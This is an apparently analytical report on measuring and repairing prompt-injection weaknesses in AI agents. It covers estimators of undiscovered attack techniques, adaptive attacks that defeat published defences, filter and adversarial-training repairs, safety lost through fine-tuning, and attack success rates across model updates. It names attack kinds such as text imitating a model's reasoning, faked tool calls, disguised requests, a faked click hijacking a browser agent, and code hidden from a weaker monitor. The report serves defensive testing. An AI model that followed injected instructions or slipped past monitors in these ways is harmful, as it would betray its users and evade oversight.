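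### Estimating what nobody has found

A catalogue can only count techniques that have already been found. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey rainforest insects, because most species are rare and no survey catches them all. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' methods to fuzzing, which tests a program with automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the program. In red-teaming, each successful attack would correspond to a captured insect, and the technique it used would be the species.

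Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species (here, attack techniques) already found contain almost all the information about those not yet found. If every known technique has turned up dozens of times, testers have probably missed few that they could find by the same methods, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

Let n be the number of successful attacks and S the number of techniques among them. Let f1 be the number of techniques seen exactly once and f2 the number seen exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed out of wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next success will use a new technique:

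chance of a new technique ≈ f1/n

To see why, we can shuffle the n successes and look at the last one. It added a new technique only if no other success used that technique, which is true of f1 of the n successes.

The ecologist Anne Chao's estimator, known as Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of techniques:

total ≥ S + f1²/(2·f2)

The second term estimates how many techniques nobody has seen. Suppose all techniques are equally common and each is expected to turn up x times. The numbers of techniques seen zero times, once and twice will then be roughly in the ratio 1 : x : x²/2. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice therefore gives the number never seen. In practice, some techniques are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be missing, so the formula gives a minimum for the number of unseen techniques.

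For example, suppose testers sort 400 successful attacks into 27 techniques, of which six appear once and three appear twice:

chance of a new technique ≈ 6/400 = 1.5 per cent

total ≥ 27 + 6²/(2 × 3) = 33

The testers should expect about 67 more successes before they see another new technique. If one attempt in 200 succeeds, as with Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest, those successes would take about 13,000 attempts, slightly more than the participants made in total on that model. A team could use this estimate to help decide when to stop a campaign.

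A single attack can shift the estimated minimum total by several techniques. If one of the three techniques seen twice had appeared only once, the estimate would rise from 33 to 39. If one of the six seen once had appeared again, it would fall to 30. The estimated chance of a new technique would hardly change by comparison, staying between about 1.2 and 1.8 per cent.

Unlike the reliability growth models, these estimators don't require all techniques to be equally easy to find. They also need only a final tally, not a record of when testers first found each technique.

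### A week of fuzzing

Böhme demonstrated the estimators by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on an image-decoding program. AFL found no crashes, so he counted the paths its inputs took through the code. The table gives the totals implied by his figures.

| Time | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | About 5,090 | 95 | 42 | About 5,200 |
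| 1 week | 5,392 | Not given | Not given | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, the estimated minimum number of paths was almost a thousand higher than the total estimated at the end of the week. The estimate after 24 hours was too low, as AFL later found more paths than that. The 24-hour figures implied that AFL had found 98 per cent of the paths within its reach, but the estimate at the end of the week put that share at about 94 per cent.

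The estimators rely on the chance of finding each species staying roughly constant. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new paths and varies them, so one discovery makes related ones more likely and can lead to a sudden jump. Ten minutes into the same run, an extrapolation predicted that AFL would reach 71.7 per cent of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it reached 83.3 per cent. Böhme expects the distortion to shrink as discoveries slow down, and in tests on six programs the estimates improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs.

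Even a perfect estimate would cover only what the same fuzzer could eventually find, and a red team's estimate would have the same limit.

Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk later studied how much extra computing power helps, in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020). Across almost 300 open-source programs, they found that doubling the number of machines roughly halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. Finding new bugs in a fixed time takes far more machines, and each additional bug may require doubling their number. This matches the Musa-Okumoto curve, on which each doubling of effort adds about the same number of findings.

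AutoPI's sweep offers a rough comparison for agents. Raising the limit from 100 attempts per scenario to 529 increased its count from 24 techniques to 31, or about three per doubling. Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and the sweep tried the techniques in a fixed order. But if agents follow the fuzzing pattern, cheaper automated attacks will mostly help attackers and defenders find known techniques faster.

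### Testers who copy

Human testers change their methods even more than AFL does. They share tips and reuse whatever works, which makes the estimates too optimistic. Suppose that, in the 400-attack example, testers notice three of the six techniques seen once and use each of them several more times in place of common ones. The estimated chance of a new technique drops from 1.5 to 0.75 per cent, and the estimated minimum total from 33 to about 29, even though nobody has learned anything about the techniques that are still missing.

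Contests encourage this kind of copying. One participant's simulation template produced 63 successes. An analyst who counted them as independent findings would think the technique was common, when perhaps only one person had thought of it. PISmith and RL-Hammer are more extreme cases, because their training rewards them for repeating what worked.

An attacker that looks for novelty creates the opposite error: the formulas overestimate how much is left to find. AutoPI's sweep, for example, tries each sub-technique in turn and stops attacking a scenario after its first success, so many techniques may appear only once because of the search order.

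Counting how many testers found each technique, rather than how many times it was used, reduces the effect of copying. Ecologists similarly record which species each trap caught rather than how many insects. Böhme describes a version of the model for inputs that belong to several species at once, which would also suit attacks that mix techniques. If n is the number of testers and f1 is the number of techniques that only one tester found, f1/n estimates how many new techniques one more tester would find. The method works only if the testers don't share ideas during the campaign, and a team of five is too small for a stable estimate. Even the contest, with hundreds of participants, provides a smaller sample than that number suggests, because about 50 people made most of the attempts.

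### The effect of grouping

The estimates also depend on how finely the analyst sorts the attacks. The table below shows four ways to sort the 400 successful attacks from the example, no two of which have exactly the same wording. The figures are invented.

| Grouping | Groups found | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 400 | 400 | 0 | 100% | 80,200 |
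| Sub-technique | 70 | 24 | 12 | 6% | 94 |
| Technique | 27 | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 33 |
| Class | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 6 |

The first row uses a corrected version of Chao1, S + f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)), because the usual formula would divide by zero. All four rows describe the same attacks on the same agent, so whether testing appears barely begun or finished depends on whether an analyst counts wordings or classes. Fine categories are also harder to apply consistently. In the AutoPI study, the average overlap between the labels from separate runs of the labelling model was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques. A stray label at the finest level can easily create a group with one member, and such groups raise both estimates.

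The same problem arises outside security. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for short pieces of text that improve a language model's performance when added to its instructions. They used the corrected Chao1 formula to estimate how many useful pieces they had not yet found. Their software breaks long suggestions into fragments and treats two fragments as the same if their words overlap enough, so two fragments that give the same advice in different words can count as separate discoveries. A stricter rule would count more fragments as different, which would raise the number seen once and usually the estimated total. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were not fully independent and that the estimates cover only what their search methods could find.

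A red team can limit this problem by choosing its categories before the campaign and calculating the estimates for both broad classes and sub-techniques. If testers rarely find new sub-techniques, they have probably found most of what their methods can uncover, but there may be plenty left to find if only new broad classes have stopped appearing.

None of these calculations shows how many weaknesses the techniques exploit. The most direct way to find out is to make one repair at a time and rerun the stored attacks. In the invoice example, removing the formatting marks stopped 18 of the 20 attacks, which suggests that all 18 depended on the same flaw. Testers would also have to try reworded versions of those attacks, in case the repair blocks only the old wording.

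## Do repairs remove weaknesses for good?

Rerunning stored attacks after a repair shows which ones no longer work. The number of weaknesses falls only if the repair also stops related attacks and survives later changes to the agent. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, worked out how long it takes to run out of attacks when repairs meet conditions like these, but evidence from real defences suggests that many repairs don't meet them.

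### A model of discovery and repair

Majumdar and Chavan start with a fixed list of N possible attacks on a system. Testing takes place in rounds, under three conditions:

1. In every round, testers have at least a chance ε of finding any given attack that still works.
2. Developers repair whatever testers find before the next round.
3. Once an attack has stopped working, it never works again.

The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most:

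N(1 − ε)^t

In each round, testers find each remaining attack with a chance of at least ε, and the repair then removes it for good. An attack therefore survives one round with a chance of at most 1 − ε, and t rounds with a chance of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the bound of N(1 − ε)^t. The rounds don't have to be independent, so testers can change their methods as they learn.

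With 1,000 attacks and an ε of 1 per cent, the chance that any attack remains after 1,000 rounds is at most 4.3 per cent. With 2,000 attacks, reaching the same figure would take only 69 more rounds, but halving ε would roughly double the number of rounds. The number of attacks therefore matters much less than how easily testers can find the most obscure one.

Nobody can measure that chance for an attack that nobody has found. It may be zero if a red team's methods cannot produce the attack. Majumdar and Chavan show that the result still holds if the chance falls over time, provided it doesn't fall too quickly. It would fall too quickly if, for example, it started at 1 per cent and halved every round because the team used the right method less and less. The chances in all rounds would then add up to only 2 per cent, and the team would probably never find the attack.

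### Repairing one attack or a whole family

The breadth of each repair makes a large difference. Suppose that 1,000 attacks work at first and that each round tries one of the 1,000 at random. If a repair stops only the attack that testers found, they need 1,000/k rounds on average to find the next one when k are left. Adding up these waits gives:

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds

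Finding the first 500 attacks takes about 693 of those rounds, while finding the last ten takes about 2,929. Suppose instead that the attacks fall into 20 families of 50, and that finding any member lets developers repair the whole family. Repairing all 20 families would then take about 72 rounds, by the same calculation with 20 in place of 1,000.

| Attacks stopped by each repair | Repairs needed | Average rounds to finish |
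|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7,485 |
| 10 | 100 | 519 |
| 50 | 20 | 72 |

A family in this model corresponds to a weakness, so stripping the formatting marks in the invoice example repaired a whole family at once.

Broad repairs can eventually clear every family of weaknesses even if some attempts fail. If each repair has a 50% chance of clearing its family, and failed repairs do no harm, the average time to clear all 20 families doubles to 144 rounds. A family that testers rarely find is a bigger problem. If one family turns up only once in 10,000 rounds, clearing all 20 takes at least 10,000 rounds on average, however well the other repairs work.

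*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agent tests whose scoring programs can be tricked. It describes a shared pool of fixes that carries a repair from one task to the others, so developers don't have to rediscover it.

### When the list keeps growing

The list of possible attacks on a real agent can grow. For example, Majumdar and Chavan note that longer conversations allow attacks that would not have fitted into shorter ones. They prove that testers will eventually find and repair every attack if they keep a minimum chance of finding each one once it becomes possible, and the other two conditions hold. But because new attacks can keep becoming possible, there may never be a time when all of them have been repaired.

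For example, suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and testers have a 1 per cent chance per round of finding each open attack. An attack then stays open for about 100 rounds on average, so about 100 are open at any time once the total levels off. An attacker needs only one. Testing keeps the number of open attacks down, and the number grows if testing stops.

### Published defences and attackers who adapt

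The second condition, that repairs work, is easy to meet for a stored attack but much harder for variants of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted their methods to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, often using fixed sets of known attacks.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
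|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Filters that screen text | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks for hijacking | 2 | One bypassed in every case; the other 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

One of the trained defences, Meta SecAlign, had allowed only 2 per cent of attacks on a standard set of agent tasks. An automated search that adapted to the defence raised this to 96 per cent. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the same search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human attackers, as a group, succeeded every time.

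These rates don't show how much harder the defences made an attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so a defence that made attacks take a hundred times more computation could still have counted as broken. They thought filters were still useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the results are strong evidence that a repair can stop nearly every stored attack while many related attacks still work.

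Later defences may do better. *SecOPD* (2026) trains a model with feedback on each small piece of its reply rather than on the whole reply. It reports that the strongest adaptive attack in its tests succeeded about a tenth as often as it did against the best earlier defence. But a defence's developers may not have access to the strongest possible attack.

### How far a filter's repairs reach

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that screens what goes into or comes out of the main model. Developers can update it without retraining the main model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that the security company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Other AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the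 filter. The process takes 16 to 24 hours and dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months.

The table shows the filter's scores on six of those threats, in the order Sangfor repaired them. Scores are out of 100 and fall when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat | Before any repairs | Just before its own repair | Just after | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
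| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 73 | 97 | 96 |
| Misinformation about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 | 99 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Role-play | 84 | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58 | 69 | 97 | 97 |

Each repair still worked after the later ones, probably because the system retrains the filter from scratch each time on all the examples collected so far. Repairs also worked against other versions of the same technique, with final scores of 92 to 97 on attacks reproduced from published research. But they helped little against the next threat on the list. The first five repairs raised the score on mathematical disguises only from 58 to 69, and the sixth raised it to 97.

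Several of the researchers work for Sangfor. Their filter screens single requests rather than an agent's actions, and they didn't test it against attackers who adapted to each update. Learning from so few examples is also risky, since *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can corrupt such defences by planting misleading examples. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of each update partly for this reason.

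### Training against GPT-Red

Training changes the agent's model itself, so it could in principle repair a weakness wherever hostile text comes in. OpenAI trains its automated attacker, GPT-Red, alongside the models it attacks. In each round, software picks a task, a defending model and a place where the attacker may write, such as an email or a tool's output. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The software rejects the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its task. Training then adjusts both models before the next round.

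In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. *GPT-Red* reports that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies, much like the repetitive attackers in He and colleagues' experiment. Using many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this problem. Attacks found against one of nine models often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular flaws.

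OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results suggest that this training helped the model resist attacks well beyond those used in training, but helped less as the tests became less familiar.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, typed into the conversation | 0.05% |
| Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Under 10%, compared with over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
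| Human attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, replayed | 0%, after correcting one scoring error |
| New GPT-Red attacks in a replica of that contest | Under 4% |
| Strong attacks from scenarios and classes left out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

The first two figures come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red*, and the rest from the paper. The tests differ in difficulty as well as familiarity, so the gaps between rows only roughly measure how far the repairs reach. The third and fourth rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same kind of scenario. A team that only replayed the old human attacks would have concluded that none still worked, but a new search found some attacks that succeeded.

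OpenAI ran all these tests, mostly with its own attacker, and the paper notes that humans might find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. In an earlier account of its browser agent, OpenAI also described a loop of discovering attacks and retraining, and wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". That statement fits the model with a growing list better than the one with a fixed list.

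Other training methods also have broad effects but leave gaps. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained a model to prioritize its developer's instructions over those from users and tools. The model also became better at resisting prompt injections, although at least one of the two tests used a fixed set of attacks. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found that Meta SecAlign stopped all plain injections but missed some that took effect only later in the conversation.

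### What an operator can repair

Many organisations run agents on models that another company trained. *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews ways to make a model more resistant to attack and finds that the model's trainer has to apply nearly all of them. These organisations can report a weakness to the trainer, but their own repairs are mostly limited to prompts, filters, tools and permissions.

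Limiting permissions can stop attacks that use techniques nobody has thought of yet. If the email assistant's software blocks messages to addresses outside the company, an attacker cannot use the email tool to forward an invoice to a stranger, however the injection is worded. The block doesn't prevent other harms, such as the assistant deleting the invoice or leaving it out of a summary. The block also stops the assistant from writing to customers, so the operator may have to choose between safety and usefulness.

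OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to limit which accounts it can access, give it specific instructions and check what it asks them to confirm. OpenAI gives no figures for how many attacks these steps prevent. Confirmations work only if users notice that something is wrong, which is less likely when they approve dozens a day.

| Repair | What it can reach | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
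| Filter | Versions of techniques in its training examples | New techniques and attackers who adapt to it |
| Adversarial training | Many wordings and some new scenarios | Unfamiliar kinds of attack |
| Limit on permissions | Any technique that needs the blocked action | Harm through actions that are still allowed |

The first two rows are based on experiments, but the third is based mostly on logic and assumes that the software enforces the limit correctly.

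### Repairs that later changes undo

The third condition, that repairs last, often fails when developers change a model again. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, repaired Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, by adding a short learned prefix to its input. The first patch cut the rate of toxic replies on a set of difficult prompts from 100 to 43 per cent. When the researchers trained the same patch further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58 per cent, and mixing in examples from the first repair did not change that figure. The rate was 83 per cent when they kept the first patch fixed and added a second, and it returned to 100 per cent when they averaged two separately trained patches.

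Changes made for other reasons can also weaken a model's safety. Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular job. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless examples of agents' work. Llama 3.1 8B then carried out 62 per cent of harmful web tasks, up from 24 per cent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash carried out 78 per cent of harmful coding tasks, up from 50 per cent.

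Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because the models also became better at harmless tasks. Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks fell from 32 to 8 per cent, but those of two other models rose slightly. The models are also old, and because the harmful instructions came from the user rather than from hidden text, the study doesn't show how fine-tuning affects resistance to prompt injection.

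A small change can be enough. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which as few as 100 harmless examples sometimes did most of the damage. Safety that developers add late may be especially fragile. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers removed a model's original safety training, then added new protection through a small update. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, one version's score for harmful replies rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning easily overrides a small update, but they didn't test this explanation.

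Researchers are also trying to prevent or reverse the loss. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts methods that help models learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) tries to copy the original model's tendency to refuse back into the fine-tuned one.

Repairs outside the model can also cause regressions, where something that used to work breaks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) automatically patches an agent's prompts, tools and connecting software to improve its general performance. Its patches had fix rates of 57 to 59 per cent and regression rates of 14 to 19 per cent. Changes to written instructions had more than twice the regression rate of changes to code. The study didn't test security repairs, but if they behave the same way, a rule enforced in code should be less likely to disturb earlier repairs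 than one added to the system prompt.

Even rare regressions prevent testers from ever finishing. Suppose again that there are 1,000 attacks and that testers have a 1 per cent chance per round of finding each open one. If each closed attack has a 0.1 per cent chance per round of reopening, about 91 will be open at any time in the long run. Cutting the chance of reopening to 0.01 per cent would reduce that to about ten.

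### Checking that repairs last

A regression suite can reduce the chance that an old attack starts working again unnoticed, if developers refuse to release a change that fails it. The automated system in *P2Patch* (2026) does this for ordinary software. It keeps every attack that got past an earlier version of a patch, replays them all on the final version, and rejects the patch if any of them works or if the program's normal behaviour breaks. Majumdar and Chavan propose a similar rule for AI filters, with one growing list of attacks that the filter must block and another of harmless requests that it must allow, so that a filter can't pass by blocking everything.

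Agents need more repeat tests than ordinary software because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. An attack has to fail about 300 times in a row before a team can be 95 per cent confident that it works less than 1 per cent of the time. Checking 1,000 stored attacks to that standard would take about 300,000 attempts after every change. A team could avoid most of these attempts by keeping only a few strong examples of each technique and rewording them regularly.

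## What do model updates and new tools do to earlier test results?

A regression suite guards against the return of old weaknesses but not against the arrival of new ones, which is called renewal. Renewal has four sources, and the operator gets much more warning of some than of others.

| Source | Example | Warning for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the email assistant's model | Usually some, if the supplier announces releases |
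| New tool or permission | The assistant gains access to a shared calendar | Full, if only the operator can change the settings |
| Changed prompt or data source | Someone shortens the system prompt, or the assistant starts reading invoices from strangers | Full for the prompt, little for what strangers write |
| New attack technique | A researcher finds a way to forge the user's approval | None |

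Operators can miss even the changes they should expect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that when a safety filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it instead. An agent built on Fable 5.1 can therefore switch models during a day's work. Suppliers also change the safeguards around a model. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop an attack that defeated all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the published result describes an earlier one.

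### Old attacks on other models

The best evidence on how far test results carry over comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each one once against the 13 models in the contest, and against two that had not taken part: Gemini 3 Pro, and Kimi K2 with its reasoning switched off. Models that cannot read images faced a slightly smaller set of 2,449. These are some of the results:

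| Model | Old attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Comparing the two Gemini models is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of an update. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the set includes 344 attacks chosen for having already succeeded against it. Even if all 344 had worked again, about 37 per cent of the attacks that came from other models would still have worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro.

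About 430 of the old attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which no participant in the contest had attacked. The test took 2,679 attempts, 1 per cent of the number made in the contest. Testers can therefore use old attacks to learn something about a new model on the day it arrives, with far fewer attempts than a contest takes.

Rerunning the contest's old attacks can't show how a new model would fare against people trying to break it. Participants developed those attacks by trial and error on the older models, and nobody revised the ones that failed on Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.6, for example, resisted the old attacks but not all of GPT-Red's new ones.

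### Strong attacks and weak ones

An attack's success on other models depended heavily on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 per cent of the time against every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, the weakest model in the rerun, worked 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64 per cent on more vulnerable models.

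Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most resistant models exploit flaws common to how models learn to follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models. The sample from Opus 4.5 is small, and participants who had beaten one model could adapt the same attack for others, which would overstate how easily attacks transfer. But the gap between 0 per cent in one direction and at least 44 per cent in the other is too large for either problem to explain.

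Passing a regression suite shows that an agent resists the attacks in the suite, which means little if those attacks were weak. Suppose a company moves its agent from Qwen3 VL to Opus 4.5 and reruns its 276 stored attacks from the contest. Essentially all of them would fail, so the new agent would pass, even though participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. A company moving from Opus 4.5 to Qwen3 VL would get a useful warning from the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus.

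A team that can store only a few hundred attacks should therefore favour those that beat the most resistant model it has tested, even if it doesn't use that model. It should also be ready to rewrite them. In the rerun, attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning worked 27 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for those that faked tool calls or messages from the user. The researchers think this may be because models mark their reasoning in different ways. A stored attack can fail on a new version only because the marks have changed, and work again once someone updates the marks in the attack.

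### False signs of improvement

When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same models, at least 50 per cent worked again on the Claude and GPT models, so up to half failed even though nobody had fixed anything.

Because an attack that worked once may not work every time, a team that reruns old attacks after an update can mistake chance for improvement. Suppose a team stores 100 attacks that each worked once but succeed only half the time. If the supplier releases an update that changes nothing and the team reruns each attack once, about 50 will fail, and the team may conclude that the update halved its risk. If the team instead runs each attack several times on both the old and new versions, any difference is more likely to come from the update. The team needs to make this comparison before the supplier withdraws the old version.

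The same problem affects Dziemian and colleagues' experiment, since they tried each attack only once on each model. Their averages over thousands of attacks are reliable enough, but a single failure is weak evidence that a particular attack no longer works.

### An update that made an agent weaker

Newer models usually, but not always, resist prompt injection better than the ones they replace. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic compared the model with Opus 4.7. Most of the tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which revises its attacks as it goes. The results below are for the models with reasoning on and no extra safeguards.

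| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: success rate of one attempt | 2.34% | 7.03% |
| Coding: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 60% | 57.5% |
| Computer use: success rate of one attempt | 0.46% | 7.14% |
| Computer use: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50% |
| Attacks from Gray Swan's 2025 challenge: success within 100 attempts | 6.0% | 9.6% |

In coding, each attempt was three times as likely to succeed against the new model as against the old one, but Shade eventually broke about the same number of the 40 scenarios (23, compared with 24 before). The update seems to have made existing weaknesses easier to exploit without adding many. This matters most when an attacker gets only one chance with each victim, as with an email sent to thousands of inboxes, and less when the attacker can keep trying against one agent.

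In computer use, both measures got worse. Shade, the automated attacker, broke one of 14 scenarios with Opus 4.7 and seven with Opus 4.8. If the results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 per cent of the time. In a one-week bounty that hid the models' names, human attackers also found Opus 4.8 less resistant than Opus 4.7, though more resistant than Sonnet 4.6.

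The stored attacks from 2025 also succeeded more often against the new model, but the increase was much smaller than in computer use. Those attacks covered only agents that call tools directly, and Anthropic thinks its current models resist them too easily for the results to be precise. A company that relied on them would have seen some increase in risk but underestimated how large it was in computer use.

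Extra safeguards reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt against Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent. Opus 4.7 had a rate close to 2.09 per cent with no safeguards, and 0.43 per cent with them. Anthropic called this a slight regression but thought the new model struck a better balance, because it was less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack. An operator whose agent handles payments might prefer to accept more of those mistakes in return for fewer successful attacks.

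After the update, the model also refused more of the coding requests from openly malicious users (95 per cent, up from 91) but fewer of their computer-use tasks (82 per cent, down from 89). Improvement in one kind of work is therefore weak evidence of improvement in another, even within a single release.

### Changes around the model

Few published tests isolate the effect of adding a tool, but results for the same model in different settings suggest the effect can be large. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt.

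The effect of changing tools varies by model. In the Arena, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2 per cent of the time when it operated a computer and 8.9 per cent when it used ordinary tools. Across all models, though, attacks succeeded more often with ordinary tools (4.8 per cent) than with computer use (3.1 per cent). The scenarios also differed between settings, so the gaps reflect the tasks as well as the tools. Still, a company that has tested its agent only as a coding assistant knows little about what will happen when the agent controls a browser.

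The effect of a prompt can depend on the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to attach a reminder to every file it opened, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder first for models that gained no measurable benefit from it, then for all models. By contrast, safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service improved how its Opus 5 model handled harmful requests. An operator who deletes a line from a prompt cannot tell in advance whether the model was benefiting from it.

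The cleanest before-and-after comparison involves a change in safeguards. Anthropic tested each of four models as a browser agent without safeguards, with the old safeguards, and with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
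| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards cut the rate by about four fifths for every model. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards would have cut it by less than a third. These models are now old, but the comparison shows that testing the model alone can miss most of an agent's protection, or most of the protection it loses when someone switches off a safeguard.

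An unchanged safeguard can also become less effective when the model it monitors improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the example of an attacker who prompts a capable model in a language or code that a less capable monitoring model cannot interpret. The monitor was adequate for the old model, which couldn't interpret the code either. A team that upgrades only the main model should therefore retest its safeguards too.

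### New attacks on an unchanged agent

When Anthropic prepared its coding tests for Opus 4.8, the existing version of the Shade attacker could not find any successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models, and it broke Opus 4.7 in 24 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. The new version had trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage a real attacker would lack. But Opus 4.7 had resisted the earlier version largely because of that version's limits. The new version still found no successful attacks on Claude Mythos Preview with reasoning turned on.

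Other new attacks don't involve the model's judgement. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July. The security company Manifold found one that let any other extension in a user's browser take control of Claude for Chrome, a browser agent. The agent waited for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that the click was real, so six lines of code could fake a click and make the agent read the user's email, documents and calendar.

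Training the agent against hostile text would not have fixed this flaw, and the agent could have scored perfectly on a prompt-injection test while still having it. The damage also depended on a user setting. Manifold raised its rating from high to critical for users who let the agent act without asking, because the agent would then read the data silently.

### Results for newer models

By the summer of 2026, the leading developers were reporting low success rates for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's more general test, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in September that Fable 5.1 did at least as well as Fable 5 in all its prompt-injection tests. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6,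 TechRepublic reported that hidden instructions had an average success rate of 3.77 per cent against the Sol variant, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. OpenAI described the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol, although it was referring to jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules.

These figures are not a basis for ranking the companies, because the attackers, tasks and number of attempts all differ. Trends are also hard to see, because developers replace a test once their models resist nearly every attack in it. Anthropic did this when Opus 4.8 brought the attack success rate on its old browser test close to zero. It hired professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complex environments, and kept 129 of those environments out of the models' training. The zero success rate against Opus 5 is impressive because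 the attacks were relatively new, but the result will become less informative as they age.

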